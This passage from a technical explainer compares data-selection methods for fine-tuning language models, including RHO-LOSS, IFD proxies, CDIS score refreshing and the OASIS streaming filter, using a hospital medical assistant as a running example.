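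In the IFD example, the perplexity of a pair's response given the instruction fell from 6 to 3.5. If the reference model gives the response a perplexity of 3, the RHO-LOSS score falls from ln(6/3) = 0.69 to ln(3.5/3) = 0.15. The score doesn't use the perplexity without the instruction, so it is the same whether that perplexity is 7 or 4.5. The low RHO-LOSS score therefore marks the pair as learned, which the IFD score fails to do.

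It also gives low scores to many errors. A wrong dose might have a perplexity of 20 under the current model and 18 under the reference model, for a score of only 0.11, because correct examples in the holdout set don't help the reference model predict a wrong number. A filter that selected the highest loss would rank this pair near the top. Mindermann and colleagues tested both rules on a set of small photographs in 100 classes after giving 10% of the images random labels. A model trained on the highest-loss images ended at 4% accuracy, compared with 50% for random selection and 60% for RHO-LOSS.

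The largest test used over a million clothing photographs from the web, many with wrong labels. RHO-LOSS needed two passes through the data to match the best accuracy that random selection reached in 50, and its final accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for random selection. The reference model was right on only about 62% of images, so it doesn't have to be good at the task. Most of the experiments were on images, and the two on text used a small model to classify sentences. The results may not carry over to long generated answers, in which only a few tokens may be wrong.

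Scoring with the current model also takes more computation than scoring with a proxy. If a hospital kept a third of its pairs, scoring all of them with the current model would take about as much computation as training on the third it kept, or more than the training if it used LoRA. The hospital would therefore save at most a third of the computation, instead of about 60% with a proxy. Mindermann and colleagues mainly wanted to shorten training time, which is possible despite the extra computation because additional machines can compute the losses in parallel.

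*Beyond Sample Hardness* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses no second model. Its method keeps a running average of each example's loss in the model under training, along with its recent rise or fall. A rising loss suggests that the model is forgetting the example, which a single score can't show. With half of the data, the method matched or beat tuning on the full dataset on language model benchmarks. But it needs several measurements per example, so it has no history to use for a pair that first arrives at the hospital in April.

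### Whether to update the reference model

In theory, RHO-LOSS should update its reference model too. Mindermann and colleagues derive the score from the question of which example would most reduce the loss on the holdout set. The exact answer calls for a reference model that has trained on the holdout set and on everything selected so far. They left out the second part to save computation, then tested what difference it made. The table shows how many passes through the data the main model needed to reach a given accuracy on three image datasets:

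| Dataset and target accuracy | Fixed reference | Updated reference |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 18 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 102 | Never (best 88%) |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 35 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 123 | Never (best 43%) |
| CINIC-10, 55% | 12 | 12 |
| CINIC-10, 75% | 32 | Never (best 74%) |

Updating the reference model helped early in training on two of the datasets and hurt later on all three. With 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 corrupted, the final accuracy was 86.1% with an updated reference and 88.6% with a fixed one. The updated version selected more corrupted images, especially late in training, and the reference model's accuracy declined.

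Mindermann and colleagues offer two explanations. First, when both models train on a mislabelled image, both losses fall, so the difference between them stays large and the software selects the image again. With a fixed reference, only the main model's loss falls, so the difference shrinks. Second, the software chooses training data to suit the main model. If the reference has learned a class that the main model hasn't, the reference gets many more examples of that class, which can reduce its accuracy on the others. The results were even worse before the team cut the reference model's learning rate to a hundredth of the main model's. They suggest that mixing holdout data back into the reference model's training might also help.

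These results are not evidence against updating the proxy in a system like that of Lin and colleagues, because their proxy stands in for the deployed model, and RHO-LOSS also keeps that model's loss current. The reference in RHO-LOSS must stay independent of the selected data so that it can be used to identify learnable examples. IFD has no such independent reference, because one model computes both perplexities.

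But a fixed reference model can't serve a hospital for years, because RHO-LOSS relies on a holdout set that resembles the training data. When questions about a new drug arrive, a reference model from January predicts right and wrong answers equally badly, so the new material looks unlearnable and gets low scores. The hospital could set aside a random sample of each month's batch, have a pharmacist check it, and train a new reference model on it. Mindermann and colleagues did not test this. They updated the reference model with examples that the filter had selected, and a checked random sample would avoid both of the problems they describe.

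### Whether the proxy learns what the large model learns

The design of Lin and colleagues works only if the two models change in similar ways, and the models may not agree well even at the start. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues compared several untuned proxies with Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca dataset. GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) shared 38% of its top 5% of examples with the larger model, while GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) shared only 27%. Since the two proxies are almost the same size, agreement must also depend on factors other than size, probably including pretraining data. Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that their proxies need no tuning, because a tuned proxy may score unfamiliar kinds of data less reliably.

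Small and large models also respond less alike on factual questions. *Small-to-Large Generalization* checked whether its small and large models' losses on individual test examples rose and fell together across ten pretraining datasets. They did for the great majority of examples in an everyday sentence-completion test, but less well for questions about Wikipedia passages. With a 40-million-parameter proxy, even the average losses agreed less on the Wikipedia questions and on a trivia test. A hospital's dosage questions are closer to these two tests than to sentence completion.

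The training settings of the proxy matter as well, and Lin and colleagues don't report theirs. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, a 125-million-parameter model did better on one web dataset than on a version with more duplicates removed. After a slight increase in the learning rate, it did better on the version with fewer duplicates. A simplified formula for a single training step shows how such a reversal can happen:

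$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\,a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2 c$$

Here $a$ measures how well the data's gradient agrees with the gradient of the test loss, and $c$ measures how sharply the test loss curves upwards along the data's gradient. Suppose dataset A has $a = 1$ and $c = 40$, and dataset B has $a = 0.8$ and $c = 10$. At a step size of 0.01, A lowers the test loss by 0.0080 and B by 0.0075. At 0.02, A lowers it by 0.012 and B by 0.014. A proxy trained with larger steps than the deployed model might therefore benefit from different examples, even if the two models started with identical rankings.

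### Whether the proxy forgets what the large model forgets

Shihab, Afrin and Sharma (2026), in *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing*, tested directly whether small and large models forget the same tasks. They tuned both on the same sequences of tasks, such as chat, medicine, law and code, with the same simple replay. For each earlier task, they divided the drop in its score by the score right after the model had learned it. A fall from 80% to 60% thus counts as 0.25. They then ranked the drops in each model and compared the rankings:

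| Proxy | Large model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 6.9 billion | 0.81 |
| 410 million | 6.9 billion | 0.90 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 billion | 0.89 |

The 0.5-billion-parameter proxy used by Lin and colleagues is within this range of sizes, though their deployed model is about twice as large as these. The agreement is strong, but each sequence had only three to five tasks, and whole tasks are much easier to rank than single questions. A proxy could forget as much medicine overall as the deployed model but forget different drug doses. Shihab and colleagues also found weaker agreement in medicine and law, which they attribute to gaps in the small models' knowledge. They add that learning one skill may disrupt another in a large model but not in a small one.

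They used their proxies more cautiously than Lin and colleagues did. They used a 410-million-parameter model to train a controller, a small program that decides how much of each old task to replay. When the controller ran on the large model, it received the large model's own losses on old tasks every 50 steps. With Llama 3 8B, this reduced forgetting to 8.6 points, compared with 12.1 for InsCL. The large model's losses could have revealed errors in the proxy's estimates of which tasks were at risk, a check that is missing from an IFD filter that uses only the proxy's scores.

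Differences in pretraining could lead the proxy and the deployed model to forget different examples. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry texts and measured its loss on 50,000 earlier instruction examples before and after. The model forgot least where the base model, before any instruction tuning, had already predicted the response well. This held even among examples that the model predicted equally well just before the chemistry training. Two models can therefore give an answer the same probability today and still differ in how soon they lose it. A 14-billion-parameter model has probably picked up more medicine in pretraining than a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy, so a fact that is new to the proxy may be well established in the deployed model.

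The evidence is less clear on whether small models forget more overall. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that small models lost up to 80% of their progress from pretraining, while larger ones kept more. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compared models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters after brief training on reasoning and found only slightly less forgetting in the larger ones. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most abilities, although small models did lose more of their ability to cite sources. The studies measured different things, from the loss on pretraining text to specific behaviours, and none compared models as far apart in size as 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on medical questions.

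The consequences depend on which model forgets. If only the proxy forgets January's doses, its scores for those pairs rise and the filter readmits them. The hospital then pays for unnecessary training, though the repeated pairs act as replay and may do some good. If only the deployed model forgets the doses, the filter rejects the pairs that could reteach them, just as a fixed filter would. This second error is more dangerous. It should be less common if small models forget more than large ones, but the evidence for that is too mixed to rely on in a hospital.

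The hospital can measure the disagreement with little compute. After each update, it could draw 300 random pairs from the new batch and 300 from earlier months, if it is allowed to keep them, and compute their IFD with both the proxy and the deployed model. Scoring them with the deployed model takes about as much compute as training it on 400 to 600 pairs. The hospital should look most closely at pairs that the deployed model would select and the proxy would reject, especially those from earlier months. If the number of such pairs grows from round to round, the two models are diverging, and the hospital should replace the proxy or score more of the data with the deployed model.

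## Refreshing scores without recomputing all of them

The hospital could avoid disagreements between the proxy and the deployed model by scoring every pair with the deployed model itself. Three numbers determine the cost:

$$\text{cost} = N \times c \times T$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidate pairs, $c$ is the computation needed to score one pair, and $T$ is the number of times the hospital scores the whole pool. Suppose privacy rules let the hospital keep a pool of 60,000 pairs, from which it selects training data every month. Su and colleagues needed about 0.39 seconds per example to compute the compressed gradients used for LESS influence scores, with a 4-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. At that rate, one pass over the pool takes 6.6 hours, and twelve monthly passes take 79 hours. The hospital's 14-billion-parameter model would take longer.

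### Cheaper scores and fewer candidates

If each score takes little enough computation, the software can refresh scores constantly. *OPUS* scores new candidates at every step of pretraining but adds only 4.7% to the computation, because it compares short summaries of the gradients instead of building each example's full gradient. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* lowers $c$ with small models designed to preserve the larger model's influence scores. On two of three benchmarks, these models consistently selected better data than ready-made small models did.

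Some scores also contain a part that never goes stale. In *Tailoring the Curriculum*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) choose worked solutions for training small models by combining each solution's quality, its IFD and the small model's current ability. A separate model grades the quality once, so only the IFD and the ability need updating before each epoch. Measuring the ability takes just 100 held-out examples.

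Other methods reduce the number of candidates that need an exact score. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) calculates full gradients for only 4,096 examples and, for each of the others, a summary that takes less compute. This made selection 2.9 to 3.5 times faster.

*ClusterUCB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes every example's gradient once, near the start of training, and groups examples with similar gradients into 150 clusters. At later refreshes, it scores only 20% of the pool. It tracks the average and standard deviation of the scores computed so far in each cluster, and draws the next example to score from the cluster where the sum of the two is highest. For example, a cluster with an average of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.09 (sum 0.15) comes before one with 0.10 and 0.02 (sum 0.12), because it is more likely to contain a few very high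 scores.

The team tested ClusterUCB on Llama 2 7B, reselecting 5% of the data before each of four epochs. Scoring the whole pool every time gave an average of 38.0 on four benchmarks. ClusterUCB reached 37.6 with the equivalent of 1.6 full scoring passes instead of 4, while scoring a random 20% gave 36.6. The team decided against refreshing less often, arguing that influence scores lose accuracy over long intervals.

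### How CDIS combines old and new scores

Cached Diverse Influence Selection (CDIS), which Su and colleagues proposed in September 2026, keeps the old gradients and recomputes only those most likely to affect the selection. At each refresh, the software works through these steps:

1. It computes a fresh gradient for the target set and takes its dot product with every candidate's stored gradient. This gives each candidate a stale score.
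2. It recomputes the gradients of the candidates in the top fraction $p$ by stale score, calculates their exact scores and stores the new gradients.
3. It fits a straight line that predicts the exact scores from the stale ones, and uses the line to correct the stale scores of all other candidates.
4. It selects the highest-scoring candidates within a quota for each data source and length group.

Recomputing the target gradient is quick because the target set is small. In one measurement it took 107 seconds, while computing the gradients of 10,000 candidates took 3,936 seconds. If the hospital added insurance claims to the target set, a fresh target gradient would make every candidate's score reflect the new purpose, even with old candidate gradients.

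The correction in step 3 puts old and new scores on the same scale. Without it, if exact scores had generally fallen by a fifth since the last refresh, candidates that kept their old scores would look too good beside the re-scored ones.

With $T$ refreshes, the total cost falls from $TNc$ to

$$Nc + (T-1)\,p\,N c$$

For the hospital's twelve refreshes and $p = 0.3$, that is 28 hours instead of 79.

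### When a partial refresh finds the exact top set

Su and colleagues prove that, before any quotas apply, CDIS selects the same top examples as full recomputation if it re-scores every candidate whose corrected stale score is at least $\tau - \varepsilon$. Here $\tau$ is the lowest exact score in the true top set, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error of any corrected stale score in the pool.

Suppose the filter must choose three of these ten pairs:

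| Pair | Corrected stale score | Exact score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| G | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| H | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| I | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| J | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Full recomputation would select A, D and B, so $\tau$ is 0.70. The largest error is 0.10, for pair B, so the software has to re-score every pair with a stale score of at least 0.60, which means A, B, C and D. It can skip E because E's exact score can't exceed 0.68. If it re-scored only A, B and C, it would compare C's exact score of 0.68 with D's stale score of 0.66 and wrongly choose C.

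An operator doesn't know $\tau$ or $\varepsilon$ in advance, but the re-scored fraction $p$ must at least equal the fraction selected. Su and colleagues add 20 percentage points to that minimum, so they re-score 30% of the pool to select 10%.

One large error is enough to remove the guarantee. Suppose the model has since forgotten J, a dosage question, and J's exact score has risen to 0.90. Then $\tau$ is 0.75 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.80, so the software would have to re-score all ten pairs to be certain of finding J.

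### How fast influence scores drift

To measure the drift, Su and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 1B on about 1,050 general instructions. They stored the candidates' gradients at step 80 and selected examples at step 120. In most tests, the pool contained 5,000 school math problems from GSM8K and 5,000 general instructions from Dolly, and the target was either GSM8K or MMLU.

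In the seven settings tested, the top tenth by stale scores missed 10% to 22% of the true top tenth, despite rank correlations of 0.952 to 0.991. Re-scoring 20% of the pool found at least 97.1% of the true top tenth in every setting, and re-scoring 30% found all of it. Re-scoring a random 30% found only 89% to 92% of it.

They also tested longer intervals with Qwen3 4B. The table shows the share of the true top tenth that each method found:

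| Steps since the stored gradients | Stale scores only | After re-scoring 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 85.6% | 100% |
| 80 | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| 160 | 70.2% | 98.5% |
| 240 | 68.8% | 98.1% |

These results support the warning in ClusterUCB about long intervals, but they also show that a partial refresh repairs most of the damage.

The 40-step result probably understates how fast the drift usually is. The training schedule reduced the step size to zero by step 132, so the step size was only about 40% of its peak at step 80 and 10% at step 120. The longer intervals come from a three-epoch run, in which the step size fell more slowly.

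Scores also drifted faster early in training. With gradients stored at step 40, Qwen's stale scores identified only 63% of the true top tenth at step 80. Re-scoring 30% of the pool raised this to about 93%. Llama's stale scores still identified 86% over the same interval.

The overall rank correlation stayed at about 0.91 even when the stale scores identified only 63% of the top tenth, so the correlation is a poor warning sign. It may be high partly because the pool mixes mathematics problems with general instructions. If every mathematics problem outranked every general instruction, the correlation would be 0.75 even if the order within each half were random.

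### The saving and a check on the scores

On a pool of 10,000 examples, CDIS cut the time for each selection after the first from 4,049 to 1,201 seconds, a factor of 3.4. The first selection still requires a full pass, so the overall speedup is 1.5 times over two selections and 2.3 times over five. A longer test used one full pass followed by three partial refreshes, each reusing the gradients stored by earlier passes. This took a total of 1.9 gradient computations per example instead of 4, and each refresh found at least 97.9% of the true top tenth.

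Every re-scored candidate has both a stale and an exact score, so the software can compare the two without scoring anything more. Su and colleagues compare them by rank correlation. In the four intervals where the correlation was below 0.65, re-scoring 30% of the pool found only 90% to 93% of the true top tenth, compared with at least 98% wherever it was above 0.68. An operator who sees a low value can re-score more of the pool.

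This check covers only candidates with high stale scores, so it wouldn't reveal that the forgotten dosage question J had risen from the bottom. The fresh target gradient might raise J's stale score if the target set includes dosage questions. One variant of the method also re-scores a random 5% of the candidates in each age group (those whose gradients date from the same checkpoint). In the Qwen runs that started at step 40, this lowered the share found by two to three percentage points at the first refresh and raised it by three to four at the second. Such a random sample would also give the hospital some chance of noticing forgotten material.

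### Why accurate scores still need quotas

An exact ranking can still lead to a poor training set. Su and colleagues selected 1,000 examples in several ways, trained Qwen3 4B on each selection and tested it on GSM8K. The table shows the average share of correct answers over three candidate pools:

| Selection method | Gradients recomputed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores, no quotas | All | 0.263 |
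| Random | None | 0.389 |
| Highest scores within quotas | All | 0.553 |
| CDIS | 30% | 0.510 |

Without quotas, the selection was all mathematics problems, most of them similar in length. It did worse than random selection even though the test was also mathematics. A random selection with the same range of lengths scored 0.323, so the narrow range seems to explain part of the loss. All the scores are below published results for the untuned model, which the team attributes to the chat format of the training data and a strict limit on answer length. Some selections may therefore have done badly because they disrupted the answer format rather than because they taught less mathematics.

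The score gap between CDIS and full recomputation is about the size of the noise from retraining. Retraining on an identical selection changed the score by up to 8.9 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4.25. But CDIS scored lower in every paired retraining run, so a real loss is likely.

One possible cause is that CDIS re-scored the candidates with the highest scores overall, which were mostly mathematics problems, and left many general instructions with stale scores. When the software instead re-scored the top 30% of each source and length group, it found 92% to 100% of the examples that full recomputation would select under the quotas. The team did not train a model on these better selections.

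The selected data also did no better than random data when used to train a different model. Mistral 7B scored 0.397 after training on examples selected using Qwen's gradients with full recomputation, and 0.427 after training on random ones. A hospital that selects data with a proxy from another model family should test the result against random selection.

### Estimating usefulness during training

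The training program has to compute the loss of every example it trains on, and *LEAD* uses these losses to avoid separate scoring passes. It estimates the usefulness $u_t$ of an example $x$ at iteration $t$ as

$$u_t(x) = (1-b)\left[L_{t-1}(x) + \Delta_t\right] + b\,u_{t-1}(x)$$

Here $L_{t-1}(x)$ is the example's loss before the latest update, and $\Delta_t$ is the predicted change in loss from that update, based on the size and direction of recent gradients. Including the previous estimate, $u_{t-1}(x)$, smooths out random variation. Setting $b = 0.1$ gave the best results. If an example's loss is 1.2, the predicted change is −0.2 and the previous estimate is 1.5, the new estimate is 0.9 × (1.2 − 0.2) + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05.

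Before training, the software divides the data into seven groups by IFD and then by type of task. During training, it favours groups in which recent training has reduced the estimated usefulness most, because the model is evidently learning from them. Within the chosen group, it trains on the examples with the highest estimated usefulness.

An example outside the current selection has no new training loss, and $\Delta_t$ is an average over a whole group. The method could therefore miss a single example that the model has forgotten when it has not forgotten others in the same group.

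In the main experiment, LEAD selected 15,000 of about 600,000 examples, and the overlap with the initial top 15,000 fell to 67% late in training. On Llama 3.1 8B, selecting once by loss gave an average of 63.2 on four benchmarks, selecting repeatedly by loss gave 64.3, and selecting repeatedly with the full formula gave 66.6. Refreshing alone thus added about 1 point, and the full formula's better estimate added another 2.3.

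LEAD's one initial scoring pass took 10.3 hours, while each round of IFD selection took 98 hours. The 10.3 hours may not include all the preparation, since dividing the data into groups also requires IFD scores.

### Predicting scores from similar examples

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Gaussian Processes*, predict the scores of examples that the model hasn't processed. Their method, GAIA, assumes that similar instructions have similar scores. A Gaussian process expresses this assumption mathematically by making the covariance of two scores depend on the distance between the instructions' embeddings, $e$ and $e'$. In its simplest form:

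$$k(e, e') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert e - e'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores, and $\ell$ determines how quickly the similarity fades. Two scores a distance $\ell$ apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at $3\ell$.

GAIA computes real scores for 500 examples early in training and uses them to estimate $\sigma$ and $\ell$. It then draws between 20 and 150 random functions from the Gaussian process, each of which assigns a score to every example in the pool. At each training step, GAIA picks one function and samples a batch that favours the examples that function scores highly. It then computes the real scores for the batch and gives more weight to the functions that ranked the batch's best examples highest.

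The best function can change as the model learns, so GAIA keeps every weight above zero. After each update, it scales the new weights to 90% of the total and divides the remaining 10% evenly among all functions. With 20 functions, each keeps a weight of at least 0.5%, so one that fitted poorly at first can regain weight later.

The preparation took 23 seconds for 13,533 examples and less than 80 seconds for 108,271. On a sociology test, GAIA reached a peak accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 64.3% for GREATS, an earlier method that picks the best examples from random batches. The results varied by one to two percentage points over three runs, so this advantage is uncertain. Average perplexity on other subjects fell by more, from 6.70 to 5.92.

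GAIA would be risky as the only filter for medical answers. Like the classifier in IterSelectTune, it predicts scores from the instruction alone, so two answers to the same question get the same predicted score even if one gives the right dose and the other a wrong one. The team also found that GAIA helped little when the real scores were themselves a weak guide.

### Why measurements of drift differ

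In CDIS, the stale scores missed 10% to 22% of the top examples, whereas Jia and colleagues found that 55.31% of the top examples by IFD were new after one epoch. Several differences between the experiments help explain the gap.

CDIS combines old candidate gradients with a fresh target gradient, so its stale scores are partly up to date. Jia and colleagues measured a different score, IFD, and compared its values from before and after training, with no part of the earlier values updated.

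The intervals also differed. The CDIS experiment used 8 examples per step, so 40 steps covered only 320 examples, whereas one epoch covers 2,600 examples on 5% of a dataset the size of Alpaca and 52,000 on the full dataset. Jia and colleagues also started from an untuned model, while Su and colleagues stored their gradients after 80 steps of training, when the fastest changes were over.

Selection size matters less. If old and new scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, the old top 10% would contain about 69% of the new top 10%, and the old top 5% would contain about 64% of the new top 5%. Under the same assumption, a correlation of about 0.75 would produce the turnover that Jia and colleagues found. The old and new rankings in that study may therefore have been fairly similar overall, even though more than half of the top 5% changed.

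This calculation also suggests how much of the pool to re-score. With a correlation of 0.75, the initial top 15% that Jia and colleagues re-score would contain only about three quarters of the new top 5%. CDIS also re-scores three times as many examples as it selects, but it keeps the others in the pool with corrected scores, so it can select them later.

### How often to refresh between rounds

These experiments don't establish how many steps the hospital can train before it should refresh its scores. Its monthly round takes 47 steps, close to the shortest interval that Su and colleagues tested, but covers 6,000 pairs, more than three times the 1,920 examples in their longest interval of 240 steps. The drift over one round could therefore be small or large.

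A sensible schedule is to refresh scores once before each round, recomputing more of them when the old and new scores agree less. To select a tenth of its pool, the hospital could re-score the top 30% within each source and length group, plus a small random sample from the rest. If the old and new scores of the re-scored pairs have a rank correlation below about 0.7, it should re-score the whole pool. That threshold comes from only 14 intervals on two small models, so the hospital should check it against a few full refreshes of its own.

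If last month's candidate lost the test and the deployed model stayed in service, the old gradients are still exact, and the hospital needs a new target gradient only if the assistant's purpose has changed. If the hospital replaces the underlying model, it has to recompute everything, because gradients from different models aren't comparable.

Refreshing scores during a round is harder to justify. Repeated selection within a training run added only about one point in both Jia and colleagues' test of IFD alone and LEAD's comparison, and both trained for several epochs. The model has less time to change in a single pass of 47 steps.

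A full refresh every six months would find most of the forgotten pairs that partial refreshes miss. If the hospital re-scored 30% of the pairs in each of the other months, it would need about 33 hours of scoring a year at the rate above, compared with 79 hours for a full refresh every month. The saving would be much smaller if the hospital selected a third of the pool, because keeping the same margin of 20 percentage points would mean re-scoring more than half of the pairs.

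## Selecting from a stream or a growing pool of data

A hospital can rescore its pairs only if it keeps them. If privacy rules require the hospital to delete each pair soon after it arrives, the software has to decide at once whether to train on that pair. *OASIS* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for such streams. *Adapt-∞* (Maharana, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) describes one for a pool that keeps old data and grows with every round. Both filters compute their scores with the model in training, so they need no proxy or outside reference model that could become outdated as that model changes.

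### How OASIS scores an example

OASIS starts from the gradient $g$ of an example's loss with respect to the weights in the model's last layer, $\theta_L$. The score is the squared length of this gradient:

$$I(x, y) = \lVert g \rVert^2, \qquad g = \nabla_{\theta_L} L(x, y)$$

If the last layer had only two weights, a gradient of (3, 1) would give a score of 9 + 1 = 10. Lee and colleagues use this score as an approximation, one that takes little compute, of Fisher information, which measures how much information an observation gives about a model's parameters. The score is close to zero when the model already gives every token of the answer a high probability, and it rises again if the model forgets the answer.

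Backpropagation reaches the last layer first, so the program can stop there. Lee and colleagues report that this adds less than 3.5% to the computation of a forward pass. Scoring with gradients from a middle layer, as Adapt-∞ does, takes about 1.5 times as much computation as OASIS, and using all the layers takes about twice as much.

*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) objects to all filters that reward large losses or gradients, because a wrong answer also produces a large gradient. OASIS may also favour short answers, since it lacks the correction for this that Xia and colleagues added in LESS.

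Similar examples often arrive together, so OASIS next applies a discount within each batch. It ranks the examples by score, then lowers each score according to how closely the example's gradient matches those of the higher-ranked examples, $h$:

$$\tilde I_i = I_i - \sum_{h} \cos(g_i, g_h)\, I_h$$

Finally, it compares the discounted score with the scores in earlier batches and turns the result into a probability of selection:

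$$\hat I_i = \frac{\tilde I_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad P(\text{select } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat I_i - \tau)}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a running mean and standard deviation, and the threshold $\tau$ depends on the share of data the operator wants to keep. An example at the threshold has a 50% chance of selection. Examples below it have a smaller chance, so some easy material still gets into training.

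### A batch with news and a batch without

Suppose the running mean is 10, the standard deviation is 4, and the threshold is 0.89, the value that Lee and colleagues give for keeping 25% of the data. The hospital's next batch has four pairs (the experiments used 16). A paraphrase of the new guideline has a gradient similarity of 0.9 to the guideline itself, and all other similarities are zero:

| Pair | Score | After the discount | Standardised | Chance of selection |
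|---|---|---|---|---|
| New guideline on a blood thinner | 22 | 22 | 3.00 | 89% |
| Paraphrase of the guideline | 20 | 0.2 | −2.45 | 3% |
| New insurance rule | 18 | 18 | 2.00 | 75% |
| Familiar paracetamol dose | 4 | 4 | −1.50 | 8% |

The probabilities add up to 1.8, so the filter selects 1.8 of the four pairs on average. A batch of four unrelated routine questions with scores of 12, 8, 6 and 4 would contribute only 0.8 pairs on average. A filter that took only the best pair from each batch would leave out either the guideline or the insurance rule, yet still take one of the routine questions.

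Without the discount, the paraphrase would have had an 83% chance of being selected. But OASIS applies the discount before the random draw, as if the higher-ranked pair were certain to be used for training. In the 11% of cases where the draw rejects the guideline, the filter will almost certainly reject the paraphrase too.

The simple sum subtracts shared content more than once when several higher-ranked examples overlap, so the discount also includes a correction. As printed, the correction can add back too much. Suppose two unrelated examples each score 10 and a third is an exact copy of one of them. The simple sum lowers the copy's score to 0, but the correction raises it to 7.1. The discount works only within a batch, so it misses a copy in the next batch, although the copy's gradient should be smaller by then if the model has trained on the original. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation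 Set* describes another method, UDS, that compares new examples with a buffer of recently selected ones.

### How fast the running average moves

After each batch, OASIS updates the running mean with the batch's average score, $\bar I_t$:

$$\mu_t = \beta\,\bar I_t + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{t-1}$$

Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.9, so the formula as printed gives the newest batch 90% of the weight, the one before it 9%, and everything earlier 1%. This seems to conflict with their aim of judging examples against all the data seen so far. Their proof reverses the weights and gives the newest batch only 10%.

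The choice of weights matters when news keeps coming. The average score in the example batch is 16, so the printed formula raises the mean from 10 to 15.4, and the matching formula for the variance raises the standard deviation to 5.8. If the next batch has four different pairs with the same scores and similarities, the filter selects only 1.0 of them on average, compared with 1.7 using the weights from the proof. In the experiments, however, varying $\beta$ between 0.7 and 0.999 changed final accuracy by less than 1.4 points.

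With either set of weights, the mean soon adjusts to changes in the stream. A month of 6,000 pairs makes 375 batches of 16, and the mean depends mostly on far fewer recent batches than that. OASIS therefore shifts training towards the more informative batches within a month, but like a quota, it selects about its usual share even in a month with nothing new.

An operator should also check the scale of the scores, because the printed variance formula uses batch averages, which vary less than single examples do. For batches of 16 unrelated examples, the standard deviation is four times too small, so the standardised scores are four times too large. The proof corrects for this, but the published algorithm omits the correction.

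The published thresholds have a similar problem. Lee and colleagues give 2.06, 1.53 and 0.89 for keeping 6.25%, 12.5% and 25% of the data. If standardised scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as they assume, these thresholds would select about 15%, 22% and 32%. The discount reduces these shares by lowering many scores. The team then adjusted the thresholds until the number of selected examples was just below the target. A hospital would have to adjust them in the same way on its own data.

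### What OASIS achieved

The main tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text, and MICVIT, a benchmark that the team built from seven image tasks of unequal size. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on two text benchmarks, TRACE and Long Sequence, a series of 15 text classification tasks. The table shows accuracy at the end of training:

| Benchmark and share selected | All data | Random selection | OASIS |
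|---|---|---|---|
| MICVIT, 25% | 79.66 | 73.84 | 77.95 |
| MICVIT, 6.25% | 79.66 | 67.29 | 71.76 |
| Long Sequence, 6.25% | 82.83 | 68.02 | 71.91 |
| TRACE, 6.25% | 57.73 | 52.27 | 53.48 |

With a quarter of the data, OASIS came within 2 points of full training on MICVIT. On TRACE, the benchmark closest to the hospital's task, the gain over random selection was much smaller, at 1.2 points. The team tested the text benchmarks with only 6.25% of the data, so the results don't show whether OASIS would come as close to full training on text with a quarter.

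OASIS beat the other selection methods in nearly all the tests. One exception was a test with the image-and-text model Qwen-VL-2.5-7B and 25% of a benchmark called COAST, where OASIS scored 39.38 and DivBS, which picks a fixed number of varied examples from each batch, scored 39.87. In a stream with 19 task changes, OASIS scored 46.84, compared with 42.11 for random selection.

Random selection compares better with OASIS when computation is counted. OASIS runs a forward pass on every candidate, which takes at least a third of the computation of a training pass. Even if OASIS reuses that pass for the examples it selects, keeping 6.25% of the data takes at least 37% of the computation of full training. Training on a random 25% takes only 25%, and on MICVIT it scored 73.84, above the 71.76 that OASIS reached with 6.25%. An operator who mainly wants to save computation could do better by training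 on more random examples. OASIS is more useful when training time limits how soon the model can learn new material, or when the operator wants nearly the accuracy of full training for somewhat more than half the computation.

The experiments were also easier than selecting from a true stream, because Lee and colleagues stored every example that had arrived and drew all their training batches from this store. The model therefore kept seeing old tasks alongside new ones. This amounts to replay, which a hospital that deletes its pairs can't do. It also smooths out sudden changes in the data, as the proof requires.

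### Which parts of OASIS help

To test the components separately, the team compared OASIS with a simpler rule that takes a fixed number of examples with the highest gradient scores from each batch. COAST consists of questions about charts, documents, icons and medical images, and a benchmark called Adapt combines four large instruction datasets. All the runs in the table used 6.25% of the data and trained for more steps than the main experiments:

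| Selection rule | MICVIT | COAST | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gradient scores, fixed number per batch | 67.16 | 29.39 | 38.57 |
| Running statistics and random draw | 72.45 | 35.28 | 44.65 |
| The same with the discount for similar examples | 74.51 | 37.29 | 46.22 |

The running statistics and random draw added between 5 and 6 points, and the discount added about 2 more. The first gain has two possible causes, because the new rule varies the number of examples per batch and also lets in some easy ones. A random draw with a fixed number per batch would have separated the two effects.

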